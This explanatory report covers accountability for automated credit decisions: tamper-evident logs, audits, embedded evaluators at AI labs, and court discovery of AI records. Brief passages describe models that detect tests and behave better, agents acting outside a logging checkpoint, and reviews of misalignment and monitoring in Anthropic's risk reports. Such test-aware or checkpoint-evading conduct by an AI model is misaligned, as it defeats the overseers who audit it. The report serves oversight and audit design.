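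The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending before the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In its *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), the Chamber supports Tesla, arguing that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented a disaster given such reckless driving, and that the punitive award exceeds the limits of Florida law and the US Constitution. Neither argument concerns the missing data. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to reverse the verdict, or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation. That would be about $128 million.

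If Tesla's account is right, the company had a file all along but couldn't find it because of a faulty index. A lender can check for the same problem twice a year by picking a few old refusals at random and having someone find and replay them using only the details an applicant would supply.

### Making later changes visible

The Tesla plaintiffs suspected deletion, and a refused applicant might suspect that the lender had rewritten its log. The lender can make such changes detectable with hashes, which are short fingerprints that a computer calculates from data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and nobody can feasibly construct other data to match a given hash.

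In the design that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes for AI agents, each row of the log has a number and carries the hash of the row before it. The row's own hash is

$$h_n=H(h_{n-1},\,n,\,e_n)$$

Here H is the hash function, n is the row's number and eₙ is its content. With invented four-character hashes (real ones are much longer), part of the lender's log might look like this:

| Row | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
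|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Income 24,000; card use 85%; address 4 months | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Version 3: score 550, refused | 7c1e | b09d |
| 3 | Refusal letter sent | b09d | 41fa |

Suppose an employee wants to hide the clerk's mistake and changes "4 months" to "48 months" in row 1.

1. The content of row 1 now gives a different hash, say e52b.
2. Row 2 still carries 7c1e, so anyone who recalculates the chain finds a break.
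3. To repair it, the employee has to recalculate row 1, row 2 and every row since.
4. An employee with full control of the database can do that quickly, and the new chain will look perfect.
5. But if the lender had sent its latest hash to an outside party every night, the new chain would no longer match the hash that the outsider holds.

The last step matters most, because without it the chain only guards against people who can't rewrite the whole table. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that a log under the operator's own control still requires others to trust the operator. Both that paper and *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) propose anchoring the hashes in a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold jointly. A bank could more simply deposit them with its auditor. Either way, the outsider sees only the hashes, not the applicant's income. Someone could still rewrite today's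 entries before tonight's deposit, so a lender that expects disputes might make deposits every hour.

### What an intact chain leaves open

A hash chain can show that nobody changed "4 months" after the clerk typed it, but not that the figure was correct. To find the error, a reviewer needs the scan of the application form.

The chain doesn't show that the log is complete either. If the system never wrote a row for one refusal, the remaining rows still fit together. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* proves this more generally for AI agents. When a log omits a forbidden action, the entries that a company submits and the outside fingerprints of those entries are the same as if the action had never taken place.

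The paper also cites an experiment in which researchers inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's software keeps about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. A test with 28 cases can't show that an outside log catches everything, but the difference is expected because the hash chain protects only what the software writes to its log.

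The lender can test for missing rows by comparing its log with records it doesn't control. Suppose the credit agency billed it for 4,212 reports in March and the log contains 4,180 decisions. Some of the other 32 applicants may have withdrawn, but the lender has to account for each of them.

### Systems that are hard to replay

A lender that uses a language model to assess applications may get a different answer when it reruns the same case. These models usually pick each word at random from among the likely ones, and small rounding differences can change the text even with that randomness switched off. The lender should log the full instructions, every document the model received, the settings and the complete answer, because a rerun cannot reliably show what the model originally wrote.

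Reruns are still worth doing. If the model refuses the stored application in 97 of 100 reruns, the original refusal was typical. If it refuses in only 55, the decision was close to a coin toss, and the applicant has a good reason to contest it.

Updates create a different problem when an outside vendor runs the model. The vendor may change the model behind a product name, or withdraw the version that made the decision. Colorado's new law requires developers to tell deployers about material changes to a system's use, limitations or risks, as ArentFox Schiff explains, but a small update that moves a few scores may not count as material. A lender can protect itself by:

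- choosing a fixed, dated version where the vendor offers one, and logging it with every decision
- running the same 200 test applications each morning and investigating if the results shift
- requiring the vendor by contract to keep old versions available for as long as applicants can sue.

If the vendor refuses the last condition, the lender can at least replay its disputed cases before the old version disappears.

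An AI agent works through a task in many steps and uses other software to do so. One that prepares loan decisions might fetch a credit report, read payslips, search the web and draft the letter. If it fetched the wrong person's credit report but handled every later step correctly, a log of only the final result would not show the mistake. The log has to contain each request, the permission under which the agent made it and what came back. For a web page, it has to include the content as well as the address, because the page may change before anyone checks it.

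This log is best kept outside the agent, at a checkpoint that all its requests must pass through. *aiAuthZ*, for instance, adds a row for every decision to allow or refuse the use of a tool. But the log won't include anything the agent does that bypasses the checkpoint, for example in a browser session, so the lender has to close other routes or monitor them separately.

Even a partial log can count against the lender. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* points out that one authentic record of an action, together with a full list of the agent's permissions, is enough to disprove a claim that the agent never exceeded them. To prove that claim, the lender would need a log that it can show is complete.

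### Deleting personal data without breaking the chain

Every field that helps reconstruct the refusal also adds to the personal data the lender holds about the applicant. Under the GDPR, companies must keep personal data no longer than necessary, and people have a right to have it erased. An exception for data needed to bring or defend legal claims supports keeping the record until the time limits for those claims have passed, but not indefinitely.

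If the lender deleted an old row, the chain would break. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by storing the personal details in encrypted form and calculating each row's hash from a fingerprint of the details rather than from the encrypted text. When the retention period ends, the software clears the details, marks the row as redacted and adds a new row to record the deletion. The fingerprint stays, so the chain still passes verification.

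The fingerprint can reveal the details it was made from. Plausible combinations of income, card use and months at an address are limited in number, so someone with the log could calculate the hash of each until one matched. The lender can prevent this by mixing a long random number into each fingerprint and deleting that number along with the details.

After the deletion, the lender can still prove that it refused an application on 9 March and that nobody has altered the entry since. It can no longer recalculate the score or show that the letter was true. It should therefore suspend deletion for any applicant who has complained, because it is most likely to need those records.

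## Having the system audited from outside

So far the lender has tested, documented and logged its own model, so a refused applicant or a court may doubt how hard the lender looked for faults. The AI Act lets lenders assess their own credit-scoring models, so they usually get an outside audit only when a business customer, a supervisor or a settlement requires one. How much the audit proves depends largely on choices the lender makes before the audit begins.

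### What to settle beforehand

| Choice | Weak instructions | Better instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Question | "Review our AI for fairness" | Does version 4 approve minority applicants at no less than 80% of the rate for the largest group? Do the refusal letters name the right factors? |
| Standard | "Industry best practice" | The pass marks that the credit committee set on 20 April |
| Independence | The consultancy that helped design the model | A firm with no stake in the model, for a fee that does not depend on the result |
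| Access | A demonstration | The live system, the model file, the logs, the technical file and any member of staff |
| Sampling | 50 files that the lender picks | A random draw by the auditor from all the year's decisions |
| Publication | The lender may publish a summary | The auditor may publish the findings and name anything that the lender withheld |

The standard matters because two competent auditors could disagree about whether a model is "fair" but should agree on whether a ratio is above 0.80. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) therefore models AI audits on financial ones, in which an accountant compares a company's books with explicit criteria. A lender can count approvals and defaults, but this kind of audit is much harder for the most powerful AI models. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing them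 puts "the cart before the horse". Their developers rarely make standardised claims that someone could verify, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control.

Money is the usual threat to an auditor's independence. An auditor who hopes for another contract has an incentive to be lenient, and a multi-year contract that the lender can't cancel over a bad result weakens that incentive. According to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, the nonprofit accepts no payment for assessing advanced AI models, though companies have given it access and free use of them. An unpaid auditor still needs the company's permission to audit it again.

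An honest audit can still be wrong if its sample is unrepresentative. If the lender gives the auditor only online applications, the auditor won't see applications made on paper, where a clerk copying the form might type "four months" instead of "four years".

### What each kind of access lets an auditor conclude

With black-box access, the auditor can enter applications and see the results but cannot look inside the model. This is enough to test pairs of invented applicants who differ only in their time at an address, or to confirm the score of 604 promised in a refusal letter. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this level of access, because it produces concrete evidence about the particular system and works with any kind of model.

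Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that a rigorous audit needs more than access to a system's outputs. An auditor who sees only outputs learns only about the cases they try. Suppose the lender's model automatically refused applicants with one rare combination of postcode, age and occupation. The auditor could run 10,000 applications without including that combination.

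White-box access means access to the model's internals. If the lender's model consists of decision trees, the auditor can search the rules for that combination. If it is a neural network, the auditor can calculate how a slight change in each input would alter the output, and use this to search for inputs that produce bad results. With a language model, the auditor can also briefly retrain a copy to find out whether the model has dangerous abilities that it normally refuses to use.

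Casper and colleagues also describe outside-the-box access, which covers the training data, code, documentation and internal test results. These can reveal that the lender rejected a fairer version, which no examination of the final model would show. Talking to staff helps too, because the people who built a system usually know where it is weak.

Companies object that giving auditors wider access could leak trade secrets or the model itself. Casper and colleagues answer that an auditor can work through a controlled connection or on the company's premises, under a confidentiality agreement. This should be routine for a bank, since it already lets financial auditors see its accounts.

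The access an auditor needs depends on the statement the auditor is going to sign:

| Statement | Access needed | Why less would not do |
|---|---|---|
| "Version 4 approved minority applicants at 87% of the rate for the largest group." | Outputs for real applicants, with their ethnic group | Invented applicants may not resemble the people who apply |
| "We searched for hidden rules that affect only rare applicants and found none." | Model internals | Trial applications may never trigger such a rule |
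| "The lender considered less discriminatory versions." | Development records and staff | The final model contains no trace of the versions that the lender rejected |
| "Officers review refusals before the letter goes out." | Logs and staff | The review happens outside the model |

The second statement says "searched" because nobody can yet read a large neural network well enough to rule out every hidden rule.

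### When the audited system differs from the one in use

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* says that the results of black-box audits are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how a system behaves in practice. This is true only if the auditor queries the deployed system and that system behaves the same way during a test as it does in normal use.

Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected the official emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the full pollution controls only during the test. On the road, some cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference by driving the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board.

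A lender could do something similar by giving the auditor a cleaner model than the one it uses, or by building a model that recognises test data, like those that fooled the explanation software. An audit can also mislead without any dishonesty. The lender may refit the model a month later, or one branch may still be running version 3. Officers may also review refusals more carefully while an auditor is in the building. A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better as a result. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists this awareness among the main limitations of testing a finished model shortly before its release.

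Several safeguards help:

- The auditor calculates a fingerprint of the model file and compares it with the fingerprints in the live log.
- The auditor draws past decisions at random and replays them on the audited model.
- Trial applications arrive through the ordinary website, unannounced, and look like real ones.
- After the audit, the lender compares live approval rates with the audited ones every month and tells the auditor about each change of model.
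- Staff can talk to the auditor in confidence.

Suppose the lender sends 2% of its applications to a different model, which always gives a different score. If the auditor replays 200 randomly chosen decisions, the chance that none of them came from the other model is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. The calculation assumes that the log is genuine, so the auditor should also compare some entries with the letters that applicants received.

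### New York City's hiring audits

New York City's Local Law 144 is the main test so far of a compulsory, published audit. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025) explains that the law has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 5 July 2023. The audit must be less than a year old when the employer uses the tool. The employer must publish a summary of the results and, at least ten business days before using the tool, notify candidates who live in the city.

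The auditor calculates an impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women. If the tool selects people, the auditor compares selection rates the way the lender compared approval rates. If it scores people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

The median can hide what happens to candidates. Suppose a tool scores 400 women and 600 men, and the employer interviews the top 100:

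| | Women | Men | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the median | 190 of 400 (47.5%) | 310 of 600 (51.7%) | 0.92 |
| Invited to interview | 25 of 400 (6.25%) | 75 of 600 (12.5%) | 0.50 |

The employer would publish 0.92, although men were twice as likely to get an interview. Local Law 144 doesn't require ratios for age or disability. It also sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that published 0.50 could keep using the tool under that law, though it might face a discrimination claim. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, whose company sells software for these audits, also found problems with the reliability of the data and with which groups the audits cover.

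The bigger weakness is that employers decide whether the law applies to them. Under the city's rules, the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters also read the CVs can decide that its tool is not covered, and does not have to tell anyone.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%). The other employers may not have broken the law, because some may not use such tools and others may have decided that theirs were out of scope. Wright and colleagues use "null compliance" to mean that an outsider cannot tell these cases apart from violations.

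Nearly all the audits they found reported impact ratios above 0.8. Hiring tools may be that even-handed, but an employer with a bad result also has a strong reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law doesn't cover it. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had received only two complaints about these tools in two years. When the comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's helpline, three-quarters of the calls did not reach the right department. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

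The small number of complaints is unsurprising, because candidates who never receive a notice don't know that a tool was involved. The comptroller urged the department to look for violations itself, and the department broadly accepted the recommendations. Better enforcement would catch employers that ignore the law, but the definition would still let many decide that the law doesn't cover them. To close this gap, a city could require every employer that uses a hiring tool to file a short statement, with reasons if it considers the tool exempt, much as the AI Act makes providers document their reasons.

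### Audits of large platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives companies less room to exempt themselves. The Commission designates online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and each must pay for an independent audit every year. The audit checks whether the platform has met a long list of duties, including assessing and reducing the risks from its recommender systems, the software that chooses what each user sees.

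Auditors distinguish two levels of assurance. For limited assurance, they do limited checks and report that they found nothing to suggest a breach. For reasonable assurance, they gather enough evidence to state with high but not absolute confidence that the company complied. To give limited assurance on the lender, an auditor might only interview staff and read the technical file, but reasonable assurance would require rerunning the tests.

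The Commission's rules for platform audits require reasonable assurance and bar auditors who have recently sold the platform related services or have audited it for ten years in a row. For each duty, the auditor gives a positive opinion, a positive opinion with comments or a negative one. A single negative opinion makes the overall opinion negative. The platform must then explain within a month how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations, or why it won't. It must later publish the reports without their confidential parts.

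The first reports came out in late 2024, and several gave a negative overall opinion, so auditors were evidently willing to fail the companies that paid them. But a platform can fail overall for not meeting one minor duty, so readers have to read the opinions on individual duties to learn anything useful. Some auditors also gave no opinion on duties that the Commission was already investigating, often those of most public interest.

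Critics have two main complaints. The first is that platforms might capture the auditors they choose and pay, as Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt warned in *Taming the Few* (2021), before the Act was passed. The second is that the Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks to elections, public health and the like, but gives no figure for how far a risk must fall. Without one, auditors tend to rely on the platform's own benchmarks, or on whether the platform followed its own procedure. The same would happen at the lender if, instead of comparing the approval rates, the auditor confirmed that a fairness committee had met four times.

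New York tells auditors exactly what to calculate but lets employers opt out, while the EU specifies who must be audited but leaves much of the standard undefined.

### A right conclusion on thin evidence

An audit report can be right without enough evidence to support its conclusion. Recent examples concern Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes assessments of the risks from its own systems, and asks outsiders to review those assessments.

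Part of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. It argues through a series of claims, much like a safety case, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report also contains a review by Claude, which can hardly count as independent.

METR's outside review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), followed in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and its feedback did not change the reviewers' conclusions.

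Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026, but they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and much less because of the company's safeguards or training. They were not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

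An audit report can be correct even if the audit was too small to support it. Suppose the lender's staff had traced 10 credit files instead of 300 and found no errors. The true error rate might well be 0.2%, and a report that the rate was low would then be right. But finding no errors in 10 files is also compatible with an error rate of 26%. To judge an audit report, a reader should ask whether its conclusion would have been different if the system had been unsafe.

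The distinction matters most when the system changes. If the risk is low because current models aren't capable enough to do great harm, that reason weakens with each stronger model, and a method that can't detect a higher risk will still produce a reassuring result.

METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict in May on an earlier Anthropic report, which argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the small sample, the framing and the coarse answer options, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence from elsewhere, including its own tests of the model.

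Anthropic then planned to revise the report. METR published both its original review and an updated one, but recommended the original, which judged the report as METR had first received it. An auditor of the lender's model should likewise include in the published report any fault the lender corrects during the audit, because the fault is evidence of how well the lender's own checks work.

### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

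METR's October review depended on a document Anthropic had written. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that outsiders need the kind of access employees have. A model can do serious harm inside a company long before release, and much of the risk depends on matters such as whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model.

Anthropic has partly done this. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun to give a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. It wants evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially.

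The first results appeared on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for speeding up AI research.

A companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to withhold information that could speed up other AI developers. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

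Deeper access therefore left readers less able to check METR's reasoning. Anthropic removed nothing from METR's October review. METR saw far more in November, but the public had to take much of its reasoning on trust. The table of redactions at least shows readers where they are relying on METR's judgment.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the arrangements. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes further terms from OpenAI and Apollo Research.

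| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people | Six people for four months | Approved staff for six weeks from early December |
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected evaluations, transcripts and safety case documents |
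| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI may request them for confidential information, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for non-public information |
| Other limits on publishing | No veto by Anthropic | Nothing from conversations with staff, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
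| What the assessor may disclose about the limits | Whether findings depend on redacted evidence | How redactions or a refusal to confirm something affect the conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI declined, and how this affected the conclusions |

Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can escalate disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

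The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limit, given Apollo Research's argument that some of the worst risks arise before release. The committee will learn of a problem with such a model, but the public may not. The rule on conversations is easier to defend, because an outsider can misunderstand a casual remark. That rule still lets OpenAI keep a true and damaging statement out of a report, although Apollo Research can then reveal that the company refused to confirm something.

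Goodfire's role is closer to consulting than auditing. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use it to improve safety, and Mowshowitz compares it to contract work. This may make the models safer, but it gives outsiders less independent evidence of their safety than an audit would.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics say the programme falls well short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, who "help you find your blind spots", and that none could read the company's internal messages. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

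OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow their pilot with a more complete assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details.

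## Producing evidence in court

An auditor sees what a company has agreed to show, but in a lawsuit a judge can order the company to show more. Disclosure of evidence, which American lawyers call discovery, means handing over relevant material to the other side or the court. The best-known rulings on AI records are American, partly because American discovery is unusually broad.

Suppose several recent immigrants sue the lender in a state that still allows claims about discriminatory effects. They allege that version 3 of the lender's model penalised them for their short time at an address. They ask for the model, its test results and the records of everyone it scored. The lender wants to hand over only the plaintiffs' refusal letters.

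### Preserving the records

In US federal courts, a company must start preserving evidence once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit, which may be months before anyone files one. A letter from the applicants' lawyer would be enough to trigger this duty. The lender then has to suspend automatic deletion and keep the version 3 model file, the logs, the test data and any staff messages about the address factor. It should also ask its vendors to keep their records.

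Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e) lets a judge order measures to repair the harm when electronic records are lost because a company did not take reasonable steps to keep them, and they cannot be replaced. The harshest sanctions, such as telling jurors to presume that the lost records were unfavourable to the company, require proof that the company meant to deprive the other side of them. Intent is hard to prove, as the plaintiffs found in the dispute over Tesla's vehicle data.

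Missing records can still hurt a company that lost them innocently. CDF Labor Law's *AI Hiring Litigation* (2026) warns that if employers don't keep data on how their hiring affects different groups, a plaintiff or an agency may be able to infer a harmful effect from its absence.

### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

Parties to an American lawsuit can request any unprivileged material that is relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, which began in 2023, shows how much the scope of these requests depends on the claim.

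The insurer UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth use the program nH Predict in connection with nursing care after a hospital stay. Patients and their families allege that the program led the insurer to refuse coverage. Federal law blocked several of their claims, but the contract claims survived because the insurer had stated in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes coverage decisions.

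In January 2026 the families filed their *Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents* (2026), which covered 14 requests. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ruled on them on 9 March in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026):

| Subject of the request | What UnitedHealth must produce | What it may withhold |
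|---|---|---|
| Policies and training | Documents on nursing-facility claims since January 2017, and all analyses of nH Predict | Documents on types of facility where it does not use nH Predict |
| Development of nH Predict | Design goals, expected benefits, approvals and the names of those involved | Source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines |
| Business and finance | Documents on buying naviHealth to handle these claims, and projected savings | Its general revenue, profits and value |
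| Investigations | Documents on government investigations of AI in these claims | Internal investigations into other algorithms or AI tools |
| Staff incentives | Evaluations, pay and discipline of the staff who recommend care | Discipline records of all other naviHealth employees |
| Oversight | Its AI Review Board's documents on nH Predict, and the members' names | Nothing |
| Staff involved | The names of those who decided 300 patients' cases, and of everyone who trained staff to use nH Predict | The names of thousands of others |

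Judge Elkins refused to order disclosure of the source code because she was not persuaded that it was relevant to a contract claim. The code might show how nH Predict calculates a prediction, but the contract claim depends on whether the company let the program replace doctors. Design goals, projected savings and the review board's papers are better evidence of that. If the families were suing over inaccurate predictions, they would have a much better argument for getting the code and the data.

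The judge also rejected UnitedHealth's attempt to exclude all records from before July 2019, when it began using the program. The families need the earlier records to see what changed. She cited a US Senate report finding that the company's refusal rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict.

UnitedHealth later got an extension, which the families did not oppose, and in May the court reset the deadlines for expert evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action. In August the two sides were still arguing over a defence UnitedHealth wanted to add more than a year late, according to *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict replaced the doctors.

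The lender should expect a similar order. Its credit committee's minutes, including the record of the vote against version 4, would probably be among the first documents it had to produce. Because the immigrants allege a discriminatory effect, they would also have a good claim to the data on who got a loan.

### When a bias test is privileged

Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software company Workday's hiring platform and every application failed. He and others are suing Workday rather than the employers, alleging that its screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. They asked for the code, data and results of Workday's bias tests, its customers' records of applicants, and the reports it files with the government on its own workforce.

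On 29 May 2026 Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ordered Workday to produce only the workforce reports. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that she considered these relevant because Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so the reports could show what Workday knew about possible disparities.

Judge Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protected Workday's bias tests. The privilege covers confidential communications in which a client seeks or receives legal advice. It does not normally cover facts, so a company can't hide a fact by telling its lawyer about it. The plaintiffs argued that test code is engineering work and that regulation had dictated the test parameters. But Workday's in-house lawyer stated in a declaration that lawyers had chosen the data and used the results to give legal advice. Judge Beeler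 reasoned that the lawyers' choices could reveal their thinking about the case, even though the code was technical.

Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, written for defence lawyers, reports that the plaintiffs said Workday had lost the privilege by advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", failing to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024, and showing some test data to an outside auditor. The judge disagreed, finding that Workday had not waived the privilege by mentioning outside court that the tests existed, and had not relied on their results in its defence. District Judge Rita Lin upheld the ruling on 24 June.

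Workday did not have to produce its customers' records either, because its contracts gave it no right to demand them. But some customers had told the plaintiffs to get the data from Workday. Applicants could end up unable to get the records from either company, much like the refused borrower in the SCHUFA case until the EU's Court of Justice intervened. Judge Beeler encouraged the parties to find a solution together.

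The ruling is persuasive but does not bind other courts. Favro, in *AI Governance*, contrasts it with a copyright case against OpenAI, in which a court treated a spreadsheet of AI prompts and answers as an ordinary business document although lawyers had apparently been involved. A company has a reasonable chance of keeping a bias test privileged if:

- lawyers choose the data and the comparisons, and can show that they did
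- the purpose is legal advice, not product development or compliance with a testing rule
- only people who need the results for that advice can see them
- the company does not send the results to a regulator or use them to defend itself in court.

The lender's May tests would fail on almost every point. The head of model testing ran them, the credit committee used them to choose a version, and the results went into a file meant for authorities. The immigrants could therefore obtain the record showing that version 3 approved minority applicants at 75% of the rate for the largest group.

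### Whether the law should protect such tests

The main argument for protecting tests from disclosure is that a lender that measures 0.75 has created evidence for its opponents, which it could have avoided by not testing. If every bad result could appear in a lawsuit, companies might test less or write vaguer reports. Lawyers also need facts to give good advice. Even when their analysis is protected, opponents can still get the raw records and run their own tests.

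Opponents may not be able to get the raw records, as the Workday plaintiffs discovered. The company may then be the only one that knows whether its tool discriminates, and it can tell customers that it tests for bias without showing anyone the results.

Companies have other reasons to test, such as to comply with regulations, protect their reputations and avoid losing lawsuits. A federal appeals court relied on this kind of reasoning in *Dowling v. American Hawaii Cruises* (1992), when it refused to create a privilege for routine safety reviews. Secrecy also limits what a test can achieve, because the engineers who could fix the model may not hear about a problem if only lawyers and a few specialists can see the results.

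Houston Harbaugh suggests that companies keep privileged testing separate from testing for regulators. This is sensible legal advice, but a company could use the privileged tests to learn which measures its model fails, then publish a compliance test based on the others. The plaintiffs would see only the published test.

US credit law has a fairer rule. Regulation B gives lenders a privilege for certain self-tests if they take appropriate corrective action when a test shows that a violation probably occurred. A lender loses the privilege if it relies on the results as a defence. The privilege covers only tests that create new information, such as sending people to pose as borrowers. It does not cover statistical analysis of existing loan files, so it would not protect the lender's May tests. Extending it to such analysis would reward lenders for fixing their models, whereas ordinary attorney-client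 privilege applies whether or not they fix them.

### Showing secrets to an expert

A company that calls its model a trade secret has a weaker objection than one that can claim privilege, because the judge can order disclosure and limit who sees the material. A protective order sets those limits. For the lender's source code, it might work like this:

1. The lender marks the code as confidential. Its opponents can ask the judge to remove the label if they think it unjustified.
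2. The lender installs the code on a computer with no internet connection, in a room where the experts can work.
3. The applicants' lawyers and their expert sign an undertaking to use the code only for the lawsuit. The applicants themselves do not see it.
4. The expert may run tests and take away a limited number of printed pages.
5. Both sides file documents that quote the code under seal, so that the judge can read them but the public can't.

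The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar compromise in *Dun & Bradstreet*, under which an authority or a court examines the contested material first.

An expert who examines a program's source code may find something that no explanation would reveal. In 2016 a federal judge in New York ordered the city's medical examiner to give a defendant's lawyers the source code of a program that calculated DNA matches. Their expert found that the program left some data out of its calculations in ways its users might not notice. But a protective order kept this finding from other defendants and the public until the judge lifted the order in October 2017.

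In *State v. Pickett* (2021), a New Jersey appeals court granted a murder defendant similar access to the code of another DNA program, TrueAllele. The prosecution argued that many validation studies had already shown the program to be reliable. The court wanted independent scrutiny as well, and thought a protective order was enough to guard the developer's secrets.

A protective order does not overcome an objection that the material is irrelevant. Judge Elkins denied the families' request for nH Predict's source code on relevance grounds, so confidentiality terms would not have changed her ruling.

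### Expert evidence and proposed Rule 707

Once the lender has produced its data, each side will probably hire a statistician. Federal Rule of Evidence 702 allows an expert's opinion only if the side offering it shows that, more likely than not:

- the expert's knowledge will help the judge or jury
- the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data
- it comes from reliable principles and methods
- it applies them reliably to the case.

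In *Daubert* (1993), the US Supreme Court suggested factors for judging whether an expert's method is reliable. They include whether the method can be tested, whether other experts have reviewed it, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether the field accepts it. Judges may weigh these factors differently from case to case.

The lender can produce the log to prove that its model returned a score of 550. If it wants the score to count as evidence that the applicant was a poor risk, it needs to prove that the model is reliable. Rule 702 clearly applies if a statistician relies on the score when giving an opinion. It is less clear whether the rule applies if a loan officer who knows nothing about the model reads out the score.

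Proposed Rule 707 would close that gap by applying the same standards to AI output that a party offers without an expert. The draft went out for public comment in August 2025, and the evidence rules committee held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments. The American College of Trial Lawyers supported the rule because AI output often works like expert testimony. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that it would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. One witness had found no case of anyone trying to offer a generative AI system's conclusions without an expert. The American Civil Liberties Union replied that AI evidence without expert testimony was already a problem, especially in criminal cases.

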